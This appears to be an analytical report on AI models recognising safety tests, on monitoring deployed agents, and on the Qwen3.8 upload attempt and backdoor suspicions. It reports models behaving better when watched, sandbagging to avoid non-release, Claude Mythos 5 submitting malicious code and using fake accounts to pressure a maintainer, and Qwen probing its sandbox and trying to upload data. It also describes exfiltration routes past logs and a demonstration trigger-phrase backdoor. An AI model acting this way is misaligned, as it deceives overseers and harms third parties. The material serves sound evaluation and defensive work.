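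cheema's complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report whether these choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

None of these methods can be checked reliably, because nobody knows for certain when an ordinary model has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one attempt to solve this problem, a specially trained model that marks each prompt it recognises as an evaluation but rarely mentions this in its reasoning. Researchers can use the marks to check other measures of test awareness. A measure that works on this model may still fail on one that became aware of tests without special training.

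### How often models recognise tests

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

A model may consider that it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting on the suspicion. But how often it suspects a test affects how much can be inferred from clean runs. Suppose a tester sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion always suppressed misbehaviour, only the other 40 runs would be informative. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 7.5 percent on the rate of misbehaviour in real use, instead of the 0.3 percent it gives for all 1,000 runs. This is the worst case, and how close a real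 model comes to it depends on how much suspicion changes its behaviour.

In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had seen Chinese models go from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American models within a few months. Neo Research used a test from Anthropic that puts models in fictional situations where something threatens their goals or continued operation. The Next Web reports scores of 60 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 percent, the highest of any model tested.

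The Next Web describes these scores as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. Chow describes only recognition, and quotes the laboratory's founder, Clement Neo, on what it "would mean" for developers' own tests. It would therefore be a mistake to read Kimi's 60 percent as the share of tests it gamed. V4 Pro's low score isn't especially reassuring, since the researchers attribute it to weaker reasoning.

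The choice of test probably raised all of these scores. Anthropic's scenarios are popular, so models may have read about them in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models scored as safer on safety benchmarks after extra training on documents about evaluation design, although they never mentioned being tested. On less familiar tasks, awareness can be rare. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) studied how hints about a preferred answer affect 15 models. For 11 of them, fewer than 5 percent of transcripts in every condition showed awareness of a test.

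Models can become more aware of being tested without being trained for it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3 during a stage of training that rewarded it for solving difficult tasks and included no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. They suspect that reasoning about how a task will be graded helps models get high scores of almost any kind. If so, awareness will keep growing as models improve.

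A fall in the measured rate can be just as hard to interpret. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found spoken awareness of being tested in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised the tests less often, or it may only have mentioned them less often.

### Evidence that awareness changes little

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (May 2026) tested whether awareness of being tested affects the answers that open-weight reasoning models give on benchmarks. They compared answers in which a model had mentioned a test with answers in which it had not. They also added remarks about testing to the model's reasoning, or removed them, and let the model continue. The results shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points.

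The second comparison is more convincing because it changes only the remark, whereas in the first, the prompts that look most like tests may also differ in other ways. But removing a remark doesn't necessarily remove the recognition behind it, because whatever led to the remark is still in the prompt. The study is good evidence that the remarks themselves have little effect on these models, but weaker evidence about recognition that a model doesn't state, or about agents with tools.

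AISI studied Claude Mythos 5 after a serious incident during a test in July 2026. It had given the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

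Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. To test whether that belief caused the attack, AISI rebuilt the scenario in a safe environment and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that this did not lower the attack rate.

The model may not have believed what it was told. However, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its reasons for treating the targets as simulated were also often invalid. This looks more like an excuse than a mistake, although asking the model directly can't establish what it assumed while it was working. Models from other companies gave similar but less striking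 results.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A developer who dismisses an attempted upload on the grounds that "the model knew it was a test" would need to show that the model behaves differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. This awareness may have considerably affected how Mythos 5's successors behaved, though it may have had little effect on Mythos 5 itself.

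### Evidence that awareness changes conduct

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, one of those successors, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. This fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

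peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, another of the results also suggests that Fable 5.2's good scores depend on what the test looks like. The model hardly cheated at all on most of the tasks that peralice's group had designed to catch cheating. On an ordinary coding problem with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaw.

Earlier studies found similar effects by changing the model's reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert rule-breaking. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness was removed and less common when it was added. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), also cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse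 more requests on the FORTRESS safety benchmark.

*Value Leakage* measured how far models' own values bias their answers without the models saying so. Adding a note that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior" greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. Without the note, most of the models showed little sign of recognising that they were being tested, so a tester who relied on their written reasoning would have had no warning that their behaviour could change this much.

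Awareness of being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release. Metagaming rose from 23.5 percent of samples at the end of the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied to 54.5 percent in the finished model, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Over the same period, in another test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether later training had taught the model to behave well for good reasons or merely to stop writing about being graded.

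### Why the results differ

The best explanation so far is that a model's behaviour depends less on whether it recognises a test than on what it infers the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation produced no significant change. Telling them the correct objective substantially raised their success rate, and telling them a wrong one substantially lowered it.

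All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real work. OpenAI's tests therefore made these agents look worse than they were, while most people worry about tests making models look better than they are.

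This would explain much of the disagreement. The lines that changed behaviour in peralice's experiment and in *Value Leakage* told the model that somebody was measuring its behaviour, which hints strongly at the right answer. A remark in the model's reasoning that "this may be a test" gives no such hint, and Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks hardly mattered. In a hacking exercise, a model that recognises a test may conclude that the goal is to break in by any means, in which case knowing about the test gives it no reason to hold back.

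The model matters as well. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded differently to the same line in the same task, so a finding about last year's open-weight models may not hold for this year's best closed ones. The kind of behaviour probably matters too, since a model has more ways to adjust its conduct over a long task with tools than in a single answer to a benchmark question. Finding out how much each factor contributes would require varying them all in one experiment, which nobody appears to have done.

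### Making tests harder to recognise

Testers can start by removing obvious clues. When Williams and colleagues read how GPT-5.2 had identified tests, they found that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Clues can also come from the computer running the test. In April 2026, AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of its research history.

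Imitation tools are another giveaway, because a made-up search engine or file system rarely behaves quite like a real one. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with a language model imitating the tools, it had a second model try to tell the imitation sessions from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6 percent of the time. OpenAI then gave the model playing the tools four aids:

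- the original session, so that it could repeat the results of identical commands;
- a copy of the company's code as it stood at the time;
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the imitation passed as real 49.5 percent of the time, about as often as if the second model had been guessing. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it with GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. An outside tester would also have trouble getting the same materials. The company that owns the code and records could supply them, so a buyer testing an agent for its own use has an advantage over a professional evaluator.

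Realism has drawbacks. A model may overlook an opportunity to misbehave that is too well hidden, as happened with Petri. A realistic test can also fail to match the conditions the model will meet after release. A commenter on *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* gives the example of a tester who forgets to include dates a year in the future. The scenarios might look genuine but lack a signal that every real conversation will contain after the model's release. The tester would also miss a backdoor triggered by those dates.

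Replaying real conversations avoids most of the invented detail and has the best measured effect of any remedy. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4 percent for real ones. For every group of traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9 percent. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

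However, Williams and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations an older model began, and might notice that the earlier replies aren't in its own style. Like the forecasts, the comparison also left out business accounts and attached files.

### Measuring the effect on conduct

Since testers can't reliably prevent a model from recognising a test, they can also measure how much recognition affects its behaviour. They can compare how the model behaves in tests with how it behaves in similar situations in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two directly. The comparison needs records of real use, and it works better for decisions that come up often, such as whether to obey a warning, than for very rare leaks.

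A buyer without such records can run the same scenario with and without a line saying that it is a test of the model's behaviour. By the formula for paired tests, detecting a fall as large as Fable 5.2's takes about 30 runs of each version, while confirming a difference as small as Fable 5.1's would take about 2,400. If the fall is large, the model's good results may not carry over to real use.

If the rate stays the same, the buyer learns less, because telling a model that it is being tested adds little when it already suspects a test in 96 percent of runs. The two versions could give equal results even if awareness strongly affects the model's behaviour. Researchers with access to the weights can avoid this problem by altering the activations so that the model treats a test as real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which this kind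 of intervention reduced a distinctive coding style that researchers had trained a model to use only during evaluations. Customers of a hosted model would have to ask its developer to run the comparison and publish the result.

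## Monitoring deployed models, and the Qwen upload attempt of October 2026

A company that monitors a deployed model sees it doing real work, so the company doesn't have to design a realistic test or guess the trigger. If a trigger turns up in the company's own documents, the monitor is already running. But the harm may happen at the same moment. An upload can take less than a second, and a log read the next morning only shows what has already been sent. Monitoring therefore works best alongside rules that block unapproved actions.

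### What a company can watch

The most useful record is usually the log of tool calls. The harness runs every command the model issues, so it can save the command's full text, its result and the task the model was working on. A reviewer can then check whether the task needed the command. For example, an agent summarising a patient's record has no reason to look up which file-transfer programs are on the machine.

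The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for this record, because a model can write one thing and do another. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) quotes Cohere's warning that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary", and recommends checking the tool call instead.

Some harnesses have a second model approve or refuse each command, but these checkers make mistakes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, discusses a case in which the checker in Claude's Auto Mode allowed a command that started a malicious program. When Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the program, the checker blocked that command.

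Tool-call logs are also incomplete when an agent writes a program and then runs it. The log may contain only the command `python report.py` and not the network connections the program opens. To see those, the company needs a record of network traffic, kept outside the sandbox so the agent can't alter it.

Such a record can come from a proxy, a program that every outgoing request has to pass through. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives a short code example of a proxy that lets a sandbox fetch web pages with GET requests, and logs and blocks every other kind. This would stop an ordinary file upload, which uses PUT or POST. But an agent could still send out a password by putting it in the address of a page it fetches, so the company also needs a list of approved destinations.

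The company should then check that the block works. Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, tried to stop a local agent from contacting unknown hosts and found that two of the fixes looked right but had no effect. A simple check is to send a harmless request to a forbidden address from inside the agent's environment and see whether the proxy refuses and records it.

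Companies often ignore blocked requests because they have done no damage, but an agent whose upload was blocked may try again on a machine with fewer network restrictions. According to KIberblick, Cohere noticed the Qwen incident only because it could see the calls its sandbox had blocked. Ordinary software also produces many blocked requests, for example when it checks for updates, so somebody has to sort the harmless ones from the rest.

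When a blocked request looks suspicious, investigators need the whole transcript that led to it, the model's checksum, its sampling settings and, ideally, the exact tokens. The tokens matter because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and the model may continue each version differently.

The last thing to watch is access to credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let programs use cloud services. A company can record every time the agent opens a file that contains them. It can also leave a fake key where no honest task would need it and raise an alarm if anything tries to use it. Better still, it can keep the real keys outside the sandbox and have a proxy add them to approved requests. This removes the secret, one of Matsuoka's five conditions for a leak, because an agent can't send out credentials that never entered its sandbox.

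### What a network log misses

A network log is good at catching an upload to an address that nobody approved. The destination is new, the request is a distinct event, and a reviewer can recognise it without understanding the model. Other leaks leave little or no trace in it:

| How the data leaves | What the agent's network log shows | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to an unapproved address | A new destination, often blocked | The tool-call log |
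| Data inside a request to an approved service | A connection that looks normal | The request's contents and the account that receives them |
| Insecure code that an attacker exploits later | Nothing | Code review and test attacks on the program |
| The host of the model keeps the prompts | The usual connection to the host | The contract, outside audits and the host's technical safeguards |

Approved services are a problem because an attacker can often open an account on them. Willison mentions that Anthropic's engineers had overlooked one such route, the address where Anthropic's customers store files. An agent allowed to contact Anthropic's servers could upload a document there using an attacker's key. The document would go to the attacker's account, and the log would show a connection to a trusted company.

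A proxy can catch some of this if it decrypts the traffic and checks the contents. Without decryption, it usually records little more than the host, the time and the amount of data. Even with decryption, it may miss a secret that the model has encoded or spread over several requests.

Customers of a hosted model also can't learn from a log what the host does with their prompts. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that encryption normally protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a prompt is in plain text while a model processes it. Cohere sells a service that uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the memory, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the prompts. Cohere plans to publish the software so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log or export prompts.

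### What happened in Cohere's test

The Qwen case is the best-documented example so far in which monitoring caught an unrequested upload by a model that outsiders can download and examine. The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has been downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times since its release on 24 August 2026, according to KIberblick.

Cohere was running the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that the incident began on a Friday and that Cohere published its account the following Monday, 26 October. The model had to write a rule to detect a common attack in which the program curl downloads a malicious script into a temporary folder and the machine then runs it. Antipov (2026) points out in *Просили написать правило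 для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин* that the model could have written this rule without examining the machine or using the internet.

In its reasoning, the model referred to an earlier exchange that never took place and wrote that it would call no tools. It then listed the temporary folder, checked whether curl, wget and similar programs were available, and read the machine's DNS settings, which determine how it looks up internet addresses. Finally, it ran a curl command to upload the text `PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123` to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. Constantin adds that it checked whether the upload had worked.

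The attempted upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the upload contained only the test string, and none of the file names or network settings the model had just read.

Cohere reported that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. Cohere estimated that if a company's agents took 10 million turns a week, as many as 100 of those turns might include such a call. The estimate multiplies the upper rate by the number of turns, and it assumes that the behaviour is as common in a company's ordinary work as in Cohere's tests. An agent that writes detection rules all day might produce more such calls than Cohere expects, while one that sorts invoices and has no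 command line would produce none. The rate is uncertain even for the tests because it rests on very few events.

People outside Cohere had seen similar behaviour before. Constantin mentions an August report on the forum Hacker News that a Qwen3.8 model had produced unrequested signed links to Alibaba Cloud storage, which contain a code that gives temporary access to a file. In September, a project that builds agents logged eleven attempts to fetch addresses on a single Alibaba host. These reports make it less likely that something peculiar to Cohere's sandbox caused the upload attempt, but neither gives a rate for the behaviour.

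### Replaying the incident

An event this rare is hard to study by waiting for it, so Cohere used prefilling, which AuditBench also used for a different purpose. Cohere gave the model the beginning of the model's own recorded transcript, added an unfinished command, and let the model write the rest. KIberblick reports that Cohere did this hundreds of times at each of several points in the transcript.

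In 23 to 36 percent of these completions, the model wrote the address 169.254.169.254, which cloud servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to fetch their own temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to get credentials, although the sandbox had no keys to return. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports Cohere's caution that the behaviour doesn't prove intent. The address is also common in ordinary scripts for managing cloud servers. Whatever the reason, a company that runs agents on cloud machines should block the address, because a real server might return working keys.

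Cohere then extended the unfinished command with the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. Any model that can write working curl commands should usually supply an address here, because curl needs one to download from. The more interesting change was that the share of completions with hosts on a watchlist Cohere had drawn up rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service that relays files.

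Much of that increase also came from the rise in addresses of any kind. If the percentages count completions from the same runs, about an eighth of the completions with an address included a watchlist host before the change (0.5% out of 4%), and a quarter did afterwards (23% out of 92%). Even this doubling is uncertain, because 0.5% of hundreds of completions is only a few. The option also concerns downloads, but the original incident was an upload.

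Critics complained that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released one transcript, the exact tokens and a script for repeating the experiment. KIberblick, citing VentureBeat, lists specialists' objections to this material. The transcript ends before the result of the upload command, so readers have to take Cohere's word for what happened next. The script has the model continue the text from just before the web address, without running any commands. The 64 addresses Cohere generated this way included Alibaba hosts, but also Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders.

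Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), a study of its own replays. Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the end of the test string and had it fill in the destination 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model named 52 different hosts, including some that looked like local machines and some that were not valid addresses.

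The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no host can have appeared in more than 13 replays, or 20 percent. This is strong evidence that the recorded context does not lead the model to one fixed destination. It is weaker evidence about which companies the model tends to pick, because a bucket's name is usually part of its host's address, so two buckets at Alibaba would count as two hosts.

Check Point also replayed the incident from an earlier point, where the model was checking which tools it had. Swapping the order of "curl" and "wget" in that check changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. The model's behaviour at this stage evidently depends on small details of the preceding text.

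### Why a replay can't show how often it begins

Let C mean that the model begins an upload nobody asked for, and let h be a particular host. The chance that a call leads to an attempted upload to h is

P(C and h) = P(C) × P(h | C)

where P(h | C) is the chance that the model aims at h once it has begun. A replay that starts inside the upload command makes C true by design, so it can measure only P(h | C).

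Suppose the model picks a certain host in 20 percent of replays. If it begins an upload in one call out of 100,000, it will try to reach that host once in 500,000 calls. If it begins one in every 1,000 calls, it will try once in 5,000. The replays would look the same in both cases. Wes therefore suggests asking where the experiment in any such study starts. Check Point acknowledges that both of its experiments start after the model has entered a tool call.

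The direct way to measure P(C) is to run the whole task from the beginning, with working tools and a blocked network, and count the upload attempts. By the rule of three, if an event happens once in 100,000 runs on average, it takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Replaying the incident in stages, with each stage starting before the model has decided on the next step, would take fewer runs. Suppose one fresh run in 200 begins with an unnecessary look through the temporary folder, one in 10 of those goes on to check for transfer tools, and one in 50 of those begins an upload. Multiplying the three rates gives one upload attempt in 100,000 runs, but each stage needs only hundreds or a few thousand runs. The result would cover only this route to an upload, and the model may have others. Cohere did part of this by sampling at several points in its replays,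 but it supplied the beginning of a command each time.

Cohere's strongest evidence on this question is therefore the original run, in which the company says the model began the upload without any prefilling.

### Backdoor or leftover

Cohere offers two explanations for the upload attempt and says it can't tell which is right. Somebody may have trained the model to "call home". Or the behaviour may be an accidental result of training, for example on agent logs that Alibaba failed to clean.

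The remaining explanation is that the model learned this behaviour in training. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated computing environments, a process Sizov compares to flight simulators, and reward the model when it completes a task. If many of those environments saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could learn to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had also picked up strange habits in training simulators.

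Security specialists who read Cohere's post suggested a third explanation, that the model attempted the upload as part of its task. The task was about curl, and people who write detection rules often run a harmless version of the attack to see what appears in the logs. Franzen answers that the task asked only for a rule, and that the rule was meant to detect a download followed by execution, which an upload to a storage bucket would not test. An over-eager model could still have confused the two. The behaviour could also be partly left over from training, since a habit from training might surface most easily when the task resembles the training.

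The clean re-run is some evidence against a planted backdoor. Back-Reveal's planted triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time. If Cohere's prompt had contained a trigger that reliable, a second run would have come out clean only about 6 percent of the time. The trigger could still have been something that differed between the runs, such as a phrase in the model's own reasoning. An attacker could also have designed the backdoor to act at random and very rarely, so that nobody could reproduce it, though it would then mostly collect whatever happened to be on a stranger's machine.

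The string the model tried to send also fits a leftover better than theft. It looks like a programmer's placeholder, whereas a thief would want the file names, the settings or a password, some of which the model had just read. A cautious attacker might first send a harmless string to test whether the route is open, and the model's earlier steps do resemble an intruder's survey of a new machine, but they resemble a routine connection test just as much.

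Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* shows what a deliberate theft can look like. Its researchers trained a Qwen model to respond to the phrase "summarize today's meetings" by instructing its harness to collect passwords, other credentials and the record of the session, and to send them all to one fixed address. The model answers ordinary prompts normally. In the Cohere case, by contrast, nobody has found a trigger, the string was worthless, and the replays went to dozens of destinations.

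The scattered destinations are evidence against a backdoor with a built-in address, because an attacker gains nothing from an upload to an invalid host. This evidence is weaker if the backdoor needs its trigger to choose the right address and the replays didn't contain the trigger. We would expect scattered destinations if the behaviour is a leftover from training, because a model that has seen many upload commands fills in a plausible address, and the addresses it saw most often come up most.

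The contradiction between the model's reasoning and its actions was the most unsettling part of Cohere's account, and it is the hardest to interpret. A model with a backdoor could also be trained to hide it, and the poisoned agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built mentioned only their legitimate work. But a good cover story would have been a dull account of the task. This model made up a conversation, wrote that it would use no tools and then used several, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to hide a backdoor. An early sceptic quoted by TechCrunch went through the released transcripts and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

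The upload's destination has attracted the most attention, probably more than it deserves. An Alibaba model would be expected to name Alibaba's cloud under either explanation, so the destination doesn't help distinguish between them. Critics told Franzen's readers to imagine an American model that tried to upload a file to Amazon's cloud, which would surprise nobody. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a Cohere model that had learned addresses from Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

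Franzen also sent a request to the bucket's address and got a reply that the bucket did not exist. Somebody could have deleted it after the test, and Cohere has not established who, if anyone, controlled it at the time. If it never existed, an outside attacker could not have used it to collect data. The missing bucket is weaker evidence against data collection by Alibaba, because requests to a missing bucket can still reach Alibaba's servers, and the company could record them there without a bucket.

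The biggest gap in the investigation is that nobody has run the same test on other models. Cohere has published no comparable results for Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models. If they also begin an unrequested upload about once in 100,000 calls, the behaviour is a general fault of agents, and Qwen is unusual only in which cloud it names. A fair comparison would start each model at the beginning of the task, because feeding Qwen's transcript to Llama would mostly show how Llama continues another model's text. Testing earlier Qwen models could also show which version first behaved this way, which might help identify the training data responsible.

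This evidence makes a leftover from training considerably more likely than a backdoor. Adam Karvonen, a safety researcher, reached the same view on the day of the announcement and called the story "overblown". The evidence is still indirect, because nobody outside Alibaba has seen a training environment that contains this bucket or this test string.

### Cohere's interest and Alibaba's reply

Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells models to governments, so it gains if officials become more wary of free Chinese models. The timing also suited Cohere, because the US Department of Homeland Security had told civilian agencies the week before to remove DeepSeek's products. In the same post, Cohere promoted its own "sovereign" models and urged governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. Bot Mutiny adds that the test came from Cohere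 Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of AISLE, which had planted backdoors in five coding models as an experiment.

This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the work, but it doesn't justify dismissing it. Cohere disclosed the clean re-run, the low rate and its own uncertainty about the cause, all of which weaken the story. It also released material that allowed Check Point and others to challenge it. But Cohere chose which transcript to publish and which hosts to put on the watchlist, and had no commercial reason to report how its own models behave on the same task.

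Alibaba gave no explanation in the first days. It was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), and by 27 October it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register. Companies often ignore such questions, so the silence is weak evidence about the cause. As of mid-November, nobody had shown why the upload attempt happened, according to Owen's *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* (2026), which draws on a report by the technology site InfoQ. Check Point's replays are the most substantial follow-up by another company, but they do not repeat the original task from the beginning.

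### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the argument about Qwen arose because people were answering different questions. Wes separates the questions of how the action started, where it was directed, whether data was transferred and what the intent was. Investigators of similar incidents should do the same, because each question needs its own evidence.

To determine whether the model started the action, the investigator needs the transcript from the beginning, including every document and tool result the model read, since one of them may have contained an outsider's instructions. In Cohere's original run, the model appears to have started the action itself. Only fresh runs or staged replays can help establish how often this would happen again.

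To establish where the upload was aimed, the investigator has to find out who controlled the address in the log at the time. This is urgent because the owner of a storage bucket can delete it within minutes. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst wrote that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The original run supports that statement, but the replays can't, because Cohere had already written the start of the command in them.

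According to Cohere, no data got out in this case. On an open network, the investigator would check how many bytes left the machine and how the server responded. A successful upload of `PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123` would have exposed no secret, but it would have shown that a later upload containing one could also get out.

Network logs can't show whether anyone intended the upload attempt. To find out, an investigator would need a trigger that reliably produces the behaviour, proof that somebody was waiting at the other end, or records of how the developer trained the model. A company can act without this evidence. Wes advises against giving the model broad freedom to act until the investigation is finished, and KIberblick argues that no agent, from any developer, should be able to reach an unapproved upload address. A government does need to know whether the attempt was intended before it accuses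 Alibaba of spying. Alibaba could do much to answer that question by searching its training environments for the bucket's name and the test string, and letting an outsider see the result.

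## What the lack of public evidence shows

If anyone had proved that the Qwen upload attempt came from a backdoor, it would have been the first backdoor publicly established in a major Chinese model. In late July, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that US officials fear backdoors that would send out users' information, but that this fear had "never been established with any solid evidence". Viola Zhou reported much the same about a week later in the online magazine Rest of World, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026).

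Nothing published since then clearly changes this. The upload attempt comes closest, but on 12 November Wes still called a backdoor in that case a hypothesis. Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for an American contractor, as Arghire (2026) also reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, but this could have several causes. The malicious files that Düzgün found on Hugging Face involved no trained backdoor.

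Researchers have planted many backdoors in open-weight models to show that it is possible, and headlines don't always distinguish these demonstrations from discoveries. The title of the Datatech Times article *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) names no developer's model and could describe either. An accurate count of real cases requires checking who planted each backdoor.

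No one appears to have shown that a major American model has a backdoor in its weights either, although China has made a related accusation. In July 2026, its National Vulnerability Database warned of backdoor vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A Global Times editorial, republished by People's Daily Online as *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), used the case to argue that a country needs to control its whole hardware and software supply chain. The Chinese state owns both newspapers.

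The Chinese security company Antiy was more careful. Its *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* confirms that Anthropic collected information about users' machines, including their time zones, and uploaded it as hidden markers. Antiy rejects the word "spyware" in favour of "backdoor risk". It also concludes that the "Sleeper Agents" paper, which some people had connected with the affair, doesn't prove that Anthropic's models contain backdoors. Claude Code is a harness, so what it collects depends on ordinary program code, which a security company can take apart and read.

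The clearest case of tampering at a major American developer also involved no change to the model's weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and off topic. A backdoor triggered only by one ministry's documents would have been much harder to notice.

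### How much silence should lower suspicion

Whether the lack of public cases is reassuring depends on how likely a backdoor would have been to come to light. Let p be the probability that a model has a planted behaviour, as someone would estimate it before considering the silence. Let D be the probability that such a behaviour would have become public by now. If the model is clean, there is nothing to reveal and silence is certain, leaving aside false accusations that everyone believes. If the model has a planted behaviour, the probability of silence is 1 − D. Bayes' rule then gives

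P(planted, given silence) = p(1 − D) / (1 − pD)

If D were 1, silence would prove the model clean. If D were 0, silence would leave p exactly where it was.

For a backdoor to become public, four things have to happen:

- Firing: the trigger occurs somewhere that people keep records.
- Notice: somebody sees that the model did something odd.
- Recognition: somebody works out that the behaviour was planted.
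- Disclosure: somebody who knows this tells the public.

D is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The two examples below both start from p = 5 percent. All the inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

| | Rare trigger aimed at a few targets | Frequent, crude behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Notice | 0.5 | 0.9 |
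| Recognition | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Probability of a planted behaviour after silence | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Silence halves the suspicion of a crude backdoor and barely affects the suspicion of a targeted one.

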